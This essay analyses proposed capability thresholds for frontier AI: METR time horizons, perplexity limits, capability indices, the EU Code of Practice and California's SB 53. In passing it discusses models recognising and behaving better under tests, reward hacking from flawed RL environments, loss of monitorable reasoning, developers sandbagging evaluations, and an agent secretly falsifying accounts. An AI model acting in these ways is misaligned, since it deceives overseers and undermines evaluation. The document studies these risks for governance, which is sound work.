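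Cotra gives another reason to draw the line lower. An hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. Many large software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continual progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the rest. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, Cotra expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. A team of agents could then do months of work even though each agent's measured time horizon was well below two months.

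### Training to the measure

*How to game the METR plot* points out that some parts of the curve rest on very few tasks. For one 2025 model, only six tasks fell between two and four hours, and most of those were hacking contests. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer that wanted a longer horizon could train on similar contests. METR keeps some tasks private and will test an openly available model on them only through a provider that stores no data. But tasks are also scarce at the top of the range. Metavert counts just five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228 in the collection that METR used until November.

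Inflated scores are the lesser worry for a halt, because a developer that inflates its score brings the halt forward to its own disadvantage. A company near the threshold has a more dangerous incentive to keep its score low, either by holding back on elicitation or by training on long research projects that look nothing like METR's tasks. Customers reward long horizons, so a company that understated its model's ability would also have to hide it from buyers, but this would be easy with a model used only internally. Independent evaluators would need access to those internal models and enough time to bring out what they can do.

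### Coding skill without research skill

The two-month figure is based on comparing writing a paper to completing a two-month task in METR's collection, but these are different kinds of work. Much of a paper's value comes from choosing a worthwhile question, whereas METR's standard tasks come with the question and a way to check the answer. Agents have already written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that Cotra says would take a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra judged that time horizons on extremely well-specified software tasks like these already exceeded 100 hours. A model could plausibly reach the two-month threshold on coding alone while its research ideas were still poor.

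This false alarm could come very early. Naam found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as the horizons models achieve on real work inside OpenAI. Taken at face value, that is five doublings, so a model might reach the two-month threshold a year and a half before it could do work of that length at the company. Differences in how METR and OpenAI time tasks probably explain part of the gap. Even an unnecessary halt of six months would cost a leading developer billions of dollars, and its board would press hard to change the rule before it took effect.

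But a model can speed up research without choosing the questions, as METR's finding at Anthropic suggests. A two-month coding horizon would then be reasonable evidence of faster research, but weak evidence that researchers were about to be replaced. The post doesn't clearly distinguish the two, because it bases its two-month figure on the whole of a researcher's work while proposing the halt to limit how fast research progresses.

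### Tasks long enough to test with

Measuring a 50% horizon of 334 hours requires tasks both shorter and longer than that, including some that would take a person four months or more. Timing four experts on a single two-month task would take eight months of labour, and doing so for 20 such tasks would take more than 13 years of labour. Even if everyone worked at once, the leading horizon would grow by almost half before the first results came in. Kinniment and colleagues already rely mostly on estimates of how long tasks take people, and a two-month threshold would depend on such estimates almost entirely.

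Such tasks may also be rare. METR wants tasks that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, and if Cotra is right about large projects, few two-month jobs qualify. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion to measure tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. This would shorten jobs that divide easily but barely change sequential ones. A limit of two months in team time would set a much stricter standard for a long task, and models would reach it later than a limit of two months of one person's work.

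### Other milestones stated in task length

People have linked other time horizons to important changes in what AI can do. Apart from Anthropic's old checkpoint, these are guesses about when the changes will happen, and only the May post proposes a halt at a particular time horizon.

| Length of task | What it is supposed to mark | When models reach it, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
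| 2 to 8 hours | Anthropic's former checkpoint for further testing | Passed by February 2026 |
| 80 hours, done reliably | Agents might keep projects of any size going (Cotra) | March 2027 at the earliest |
| 334 hours | Halt development (the May post) | October 2027 |
| 1,000 hours | Research inside a company goes about twice as fast (*METR Time Horizons*) | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours at 80% success | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI (Kokotajlo) | April 2029 |

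The last row is Kokotajlo's estimate from April 2026, cut from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With GPT-5's gap between success rates, it equals a 50% horizon of about 11,000 hours, more than 30 times the proposed halt. On that estimate, a two-month limit would give about a year and a half of warning before AI could replace a company's programmers, which is a much kinder verdict than the November forecasts allow. (Kokotajlo expected growth to accelerate, and so put the milestone itself in mid-2028.)

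These guesses differ by far more than any error in METR's measurements, so deciding where to draw the line is harder than measuring the horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had based their forecasts of automated coding on METR's measure, but by August they thought it was unclear which horizon corresponded to automated coding, or whether any finite one did (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Those companies hold the best data on this speedup, so a limit based on it would need the kind of inside access that METR had at Anthropic.

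## The proposal to limit general capability, measured by text prediction

Measuring a two-month time horizon would take years of human labour. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed a general measure that takes much less work, which a developer can compute by running a model over a body of text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability.

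The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer could exceed each limit only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason for the limits, which is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits would therefore apply even to a model with no known dangerous skill, which a domain threshold would not cover.

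*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. The post says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as the post, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, although a company that took the second principle seriously would have to stop whenever it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough.

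### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

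Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model did as well as one that narrowed each word down to four equally likely candidates. A perfect predictor would score 1. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

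Good prediction also allows good compression, because a program needs fewer bits to store a word to which the model gave a high probability. In the example, it needs two bits per word on average. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) bases the case for the measure on this link. He argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a vast amount of text, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

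Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to about 47% for the mathematical model. Nobody could have predicted the later model's abilities from that increase of seven percentage points.

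Pachocki sees this unpredictability as a reason to set limits. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

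Perplexity also has practical advantages over the measures considered so far. It summarises broad ability in one number and does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent. The measurement requires no internet access or tools, so it could not lead to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Testers don't need to work out which prompts or software bring out the model's best performance.

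But no point on the perplexity scale corresponds to human ability. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show how a model compares with a person. A time horizon at least compares the model with a human worker.

### Anthropic's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own losses in return, and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. His main evidence compares each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply.

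| Model | Loss after pretraining | Index score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

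Each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, stayed there until at least February 2025, and had dropped to 0.250 by April 2026. The unreleased model is the most capable one that Anthropic uses internally, so a limit that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

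Kaplan thinks loss is a better guide to capability than computing power. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 uses that number to decide which models count as frontier models. Better algorithms have allowed Anthropic to make stronger models without passing that threshold.

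### What the measure leaves out

Loss does not measure improvements from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan describes loss as giving a "lower bound" on capability but no upper bound. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a high loss may be too.

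A limit on text-prediction loss would raise few false alarms about general capability, but it could miss a great deal. o3 beat most expert virologists on a written test, yet its loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's. The time horizon has the opposite weakness, because its high scores are less reliable than its low ones.

The omission matters even more for long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, often with tools, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. This can teach the model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, none of which necessarily helps it predict the next word of an unfamiliar document. Between the GPT-4 era and o3, the time horizons that METR measured grew at least fivefold, while text prediction hardly improved.

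Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models, including useful coding agents. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has fallen quickly again, so a limit set today would restrict developers more than one set in 2023 would have.

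Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

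If that ratio held at the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else. Halving the pace would still double the time available to prepare safeguards. Ivanov also found that the result hardly changed when the test text was web pages instead of code. This partly answers a critic who suspected that OpenAI's measure looked good because newer models train on more code.

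### How a developer could game it

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to raise their models' measured loss, which they could do with little sacrifice. Kaplan lists several methods, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, training for an additional goal besides next-token prediction, and letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable the model is.

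Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse without losing sales. But to get a low score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors could catch that lie more easily. This argument is good for released models but weaker for internal ones, because a company could keep their index scores low by putting little effort into the tests.

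Honest companies would also get different scores for reasons unrelated to ability. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction. A common limit would need such a correction, and every company would need to be tested on the same secret text.

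The formula for perplexity also penalises confident mistakes very heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and one in a million on the tenth, so it gets nine right and has a perplexity of about 4. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on six questions and 40% on the other four, so it gets only six right but has a perplexity of about 2. Such measurement errors should partly cancel out over a large body of text, but they are another reason not to put much weight on a small difference near a limit.

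### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining might make AI more dangerous. Developers would have a reason to build smaller pretrained models and do much more reinforcement learning on them. They could also move some text prediction into the later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek a high score by improper means. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

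Anthropic also compared four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. On its automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan attributes this to models with stronger pretraining generalising better from lessons about good behaviour. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it covers only four models from one company.

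OpenAI also has a reason to worry about pretraining. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. The disagreement is about which stage of training makes models harder to oversee, and neither company has published a test that would settle it.

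If Kaplan is right about the incentive, a general limit could increase the danger from long-running agents. Developers would improve what text prediction doesn't measure, which is largely the ability to keep working towards a goal. A company could stay below the limit for years while its agents progressed from day-long tasks to month-long ones.

Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements" besides perplexity, so these objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan links this to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new internal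 model for AI research.

### How a capability index works

A capability index includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but it requires a way to combine scores from very different tests. The method, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a, and the model's expected score is

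score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer looks for the values of θ, d and a that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark. If an old model and a middling one took an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one took a hard benchmark, the middling model's scores make it possible to compare the old model with the new one.

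According to *Epoch AI*, a reference entry on the research group that created the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A common limit on index scores would require every company to use the same version, including the benchmarks Anthropic now keeps private.

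The formula gives each model a single ability value, so it assumes that one common factor drives all the scores. It would produce an index even if that assumption were poor. For example, a model that was excellent at hacking and weak at biology would get a middling index value, from which readers could not see either the strength or the weakness.

### How far scores rise together

The assumption holds fairly well across models of very different strength. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined dozens of openly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One common factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and three factors for about 97%. The second and third mainly reflected reasoning and programming. Similarly, in Ivanov's data, models that predict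 one broad mix of text well also tend to predict the others well.

If the common factor accounts for 80% of the variation, 20% remains, and the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45. Models with the same general ability would therefore still differ on a typical benchmark by nearly half as much as the whole group does.

Even that figure probably overstates how useful general ability is for setting thresholds. The 2024 group ran from very small models to large ones, and a wide range makes any shared factor look stronger. Among schoolchildren aged five to 18, for example, those who read faster also tend to run faster, but within a single class the two may have little connection. Frontier models are more like the single class because their general scores are similar, so more of the difference between them lies in particular skills. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index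 but differ in how well they do Epoch's own work.

Cyber and biology both show these differences. In cyber, Claude Mythos Preview was months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. In biology, GPT-6.2 Astra showed no distinct jump, despite OpenAI's rapid gains in text prediction during 2026. A limit on general capability would probably have taken effect at roughly the right time for an average model, but it would have been months late for one that was unusually good at hacking.

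Developers also create some of these differences on purpose. A company can remove pathogen research from the training data, which lowers the model's skill at virology but barely affects its other abilities. A domain threshold would give the company a reason to do this, because the safer model could stay below it. A general limit would apply equally to the filtered and unfiltered models, so it would give developers no reason to remove the data.

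### Order and distance

Even if capabilities in every field rose together, a general limit would still depend on what the numbers on its scale mean. Lewis's doubt about benchmarks, that they rank models without showing how far apart they are, applies to any such scale. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, but the difference in hardness between corundum (9) and diamond (10) is far larger than that between topaz (8) and corundum.

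The steps of a capability index are equal only in that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Each point may not add equally to what a model can do in the world, or to the danger it poses. A rise from 170 to 175 might make a model slightly better at spreadsheets, while a rise from 175 to 180 might enable it to break into a hardened server.

The choice of scale can change whether progress seems to be accelerating. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, while the index showed no comparable acceleration, even though both scales cover many of the same models. Neither scale has steps of a known size, so it is not possible to tell from the data which rate is real.

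To apply a fixed threshold, a company only needs to know whether its model is above or below it, so the scale only has to rank models in the right order. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change that order. The distances between scores matter when the company estimates how much warning it has, spaces a series of limits evenly, or applies a rule about speed such as Anthropic's. Lewis's argument therefore weakens forecasts and speed-based thresholds much more than fixed ones.

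Pachocki's limits would mostly need a scale that ranks models in the right order of capability, because a developer could move past each limit by reaching a milestone in monitoring, however far away the next limit was. Someone would still have to choose where to put the next limit, and the scale doesn't help with that. Ranking models by perplexity also sometimes gets the order wrong, since it puts GPT-4.5 above o3.

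## Rules with two stages: a general trigger for testing, domain triggers for safeguards

Under a two-stage rule, a rough measure of general ability triggers careful tests in each field of harm, and only the results of those tests trigger safeguards. The general measure sometimes ranks models in the wrong order, which makes it a poor reason to halt a company's work, but it may be good enough to decide which models need a closer look. Since testing costs far less than a halt, the rule's writers can set the general trigger low.

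### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for companies whose models are well behind the best. Such a company may treat a model as safe while three conditions hold:

1. The model scores below a limit on every one of several general benchmarks. The limits sit below the best scores of early 2024.
2. It also scores below a limit on cheap tests related to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research.
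3. The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company must start full tests for dangerous capabilities. METR leaves the limits blank, so the limits below are invented, as are the model's scores. The last column gives real scores that METR lists for reference.

| Test | Company's limit | Company's model | A leading model of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
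| **General ability** | | | |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 80% | 78% | 86% (GPT-4o) |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 70% | 73% | 77% (GPT-4o) |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 85% | 81% | 91% (GPT-4o) |
| **Fields of harm** | | | |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 44% | 57% (GPT-4o) |
| Finding software flaws (eyeballvul) | 10% | 6% | 13% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Programming problems, as a sign of ability at AI research (LiveCodeBench) | 40% | 33% | 49% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

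The model has passed one limit, in mathematics, which is enough to require the company to look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do and that this one can't. The company must try as hard to get the model to do these tasks as a thief with the weights would, for example by training it on harmful tasks or running several copies together. Sometimes the company may instead argue that the model is generally weaker than one testers have already examined.

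If the tests show that a model is below the dangerous levels, the company needs no new safeguards. But before it trains a stronger model, an outside body must approve its written argument that the new model will stay below them too. The company must also repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months.

Now suppose the next model does help non-experts with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. The company must protect the model's weights against most criminal groups, and the model's refusals or filters must prove effective before release. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it must halt development.

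Six months is a long gap between tests at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in that time. This matters less for the companies METR had in mind, which can anticipate new capabilities by watching the leading companies.

None of the general benchmarks in the template measures long tasks. The accounting agent that rebuilds a firm's books over a month would probably exceed a limit on general knowledge or coding. It would then be tested for weapons, hacking and AI research, show nothing alarming, and start work with no extra safeguards. METR offers the benchmarks only as examples, so a company could add a time horizon to the list. Exceeding that limit would trigger the same domain tests, with the same result.

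### The effect on misses and false alarms

Domain tests that run only after a general trigger can clear a model the trigger flagged, but they can't catch one it missed. If the trigger catches 90% of dangerous models and the domain tests catch 90% of those, the whole rule catches 81%. If the trigger flags half of all harmless models and the domain tests wrongly flag a tenth of those, only 5% of harmless models face needless safeguards.

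METR's template limits the extra misses by starting the full tests when any of the three conditions is met. If the quick hazard tests caught 70% of the dangerous models that the general benchmarks overlooked, 97% of dangerous models would reach the full tests and the rule would catch about 87%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a general trigger works better with a few crude domain tests alongside it from the start.

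A general trigger could also require developers to isolate and monitor the domain tests, a precaution OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in. The template does not include this step, and under its instructions testers connect the model to whatever tools will most improve its chances of success.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

European law has a similar structure, with computing power as the general trigger. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

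The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet those duties. A company that signs the Code compiles its own list of risks the model might pose, and it always assesses four that the Code specifies. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive hacking among them, and the fourth is harmful manipulation. For each risk the company writes scenarios, runs tests, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

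Autonomy comes up in several places, most of which the European Commission lists in its guidance on AI agents.

| Where | What it covers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Recital 111 and Annex XIII, point (e) | Level of autonomy, access to tools | Deciding whether to designate a model |
| Code, Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | Operating autonomously, long-horizon planning | Analysing where a risk comes from |
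| Code, Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Tools, human oversight, interaction with other AI systems | Analysing where a risk comes from |
| Code, Appendix 1.4 | Loss of control | A risk that signatories must always assess |
| Code, Measure 5.1, point 7, and Appendix 3.2 | Use of models as agents | Choosing safeguards and designing tests |

A rise in general autonomy could therefore bring a model under the systemic-risk rules even if its training used little computing power. Recital 111 lists the "level of autonomy and scalability" as a reason for designation, and the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". But the Commission has to decide case by case, and no level of autonomy triggers designation automatically.

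For a model already under the rules, greater autonomy alone would lead mainly to more assessment. A signatory must review its framework if it has reasonable grounds to think that changed capabilities have seriously weakened the framework. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, which it might define by elapsed time, computing power or the tools a model can use. It could also use a time horizon, but it doesn't have to. New safeguards follow only if the signatory concludes that some risk has become unacceptable.

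The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A general measure would probably help signatories most with this kind of forecast, because a trend in time horizons can at least suggest dates.

### California's SB 53

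SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, it requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and lets California's attorney general seek civil penalties. Its general trigger is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure. The law sets no domain thresholds itself and relies on each developer's own framework for them.

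*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning. Policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, and policymakers who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives public bodies some power to check. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). (One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

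SB 53 addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model does any of three things: gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law treats unsupervised conduct and loss of control as ways harm can happen, but it does not set a level of ability at which either becomes a concern.

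As a result, a rise in general autonomy alone triggers no fixed duty in California. A developer must say how it assesses catastrophic risks and then follow its own framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, has had no threshold for general autonomy since 2025. Under such a framework, a developer need not do anything new when an agent's horizon grows from a day to a month, unless its own assessment finds a catastrophic risk or an incident occurs that it must report.

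The computing threshold is also a weakness, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. The later stage may not catch models that the general trigger misses. The European threshold would catch more of Anthropic's models, but any fixed threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, which is why the AI Act lets the Commission change the number.

*Trust but Verify* says officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports, and that California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Other states have begun to copy California's design, so its choice to let developers set the thresholds may spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts are converging on published safety frameworks.

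### Amodei's principles for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for laws on frontier AI: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. Some name hazards and others refer to general ability.

Under the testing principle, Amodei wants tests for "biology, cybersecurity, loss of control" and other national security risks, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk were unacceptable. In June, Amodei's list for mandatory testing had also included automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but by November that danger had its own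 principle.

The new principle uses a general trigger. A frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help build later frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The last principle is also general. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei had considered capping the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety and security. This approach is attractive because a company can earn permission by making its models safer.

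Unlike METR's design, the waiting period lets a general gain in ability trigger a restriction without a domain test. A false alarm would still do fairly little harm, because the company could use the model for other work in the meantime and the restriction would end by itself. Greater autonomy alone would probably count as a significant gain, since the ability to do long tasks is a large part of what makes a model useful for research, but a law would have to define how much is "significantly greater".

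A waiting period might not gain much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own voluntary wait of 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer period, and prefers a cap on computing power for research to thresholds that depend on contested judgements of safety. A cap avoids those judgements, but a company with better safeguards would face the same limit.

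### What 166 experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts which kinds of threshold they favoured. Researchers from GovAI, Oxford and the OECD ran the survey in September and October 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean rating |
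|---|---|
| Companies should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| Computing power alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds of different types should use different measures | 1.13 |
| Different capabilities need different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Computing power should pick out models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
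| Some thresholds should use computing power | 0.28 |

These answers fit a two-stage rule quite well, with a rough measure for choosing which models to examine and separate capability thresholds for safeguards. But support for the rough measure was lukewarm and varied by sector. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using computing power to select models (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). About a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the difference depends on the answers of roughly 25 people.

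The ratings provide little evidence about general autonomy because respondents were not asked to choose between a general trigger and domain triggers. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 11 brought up autonomy as a basis for thresholds. One mentioned interactions among several AI agents, which proved very important in July 2026. The experts answered the survey before AI agents could do anything close to a week's work, and some might rate autonomy higher today.

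### Specialised models that never reach the domain tests

A small model trained only on biological data might score zero on exam questions and still help someone design a dangerous protein. A trigger based on general benchmarks would never lead to domain tests for such a model. METR's third condition is meant for this case, and METR adds that biological design tools may need measures beyond those in the template.

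The laws are weaker for specialised models, which may need far less computing power than either threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only general-purpose ones. When a general-purpose agent runs a specialised tool, the rules may cover the agent but not the tool.

METR's exception works only because somebody already knows that biological data is a warning sign. A general trigger needs specialists to identify such signs in their fields, and it will still miss a specialised danger that none of them has noticed. General measures can also miss gains in broadly capable models. Kaplan points out, for example, that pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning.

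### Dangers that belong to no listed field

The opposite problem arises when a model sets off the general trigger but the domain tests find no dangerous capability. Safeguards designed for weapons or hacking, such as refusing questions about pathogens or protecting the weights from theft, would do nothing about an agent that secretly falsifies a company's accounts because it was rewarded for good quarterly results.

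Supporters of the two-stage design can reply that loss of control is already one of the listed risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, count both SB 53 and the EU's Code among the rules that address it. If an agent pursues something its operators did not want and they can't stop it, the danger falls under loss of control, whatever field the agent works in.

This fills much of the gap, but it leaves out agents that do what they are told. If a criminal orders a thousand agents to run a month-long fraud, the agents are still under the criminal's control. SB 53 would cover the fraud if the agents worked without meaningful oversight and the damage exceeded $1 billion. In Europe, a company would have to find the risk through its own search, which is a good reason for the Code to require a search beyond the four listed risks.

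### How anyone would measure loss of control

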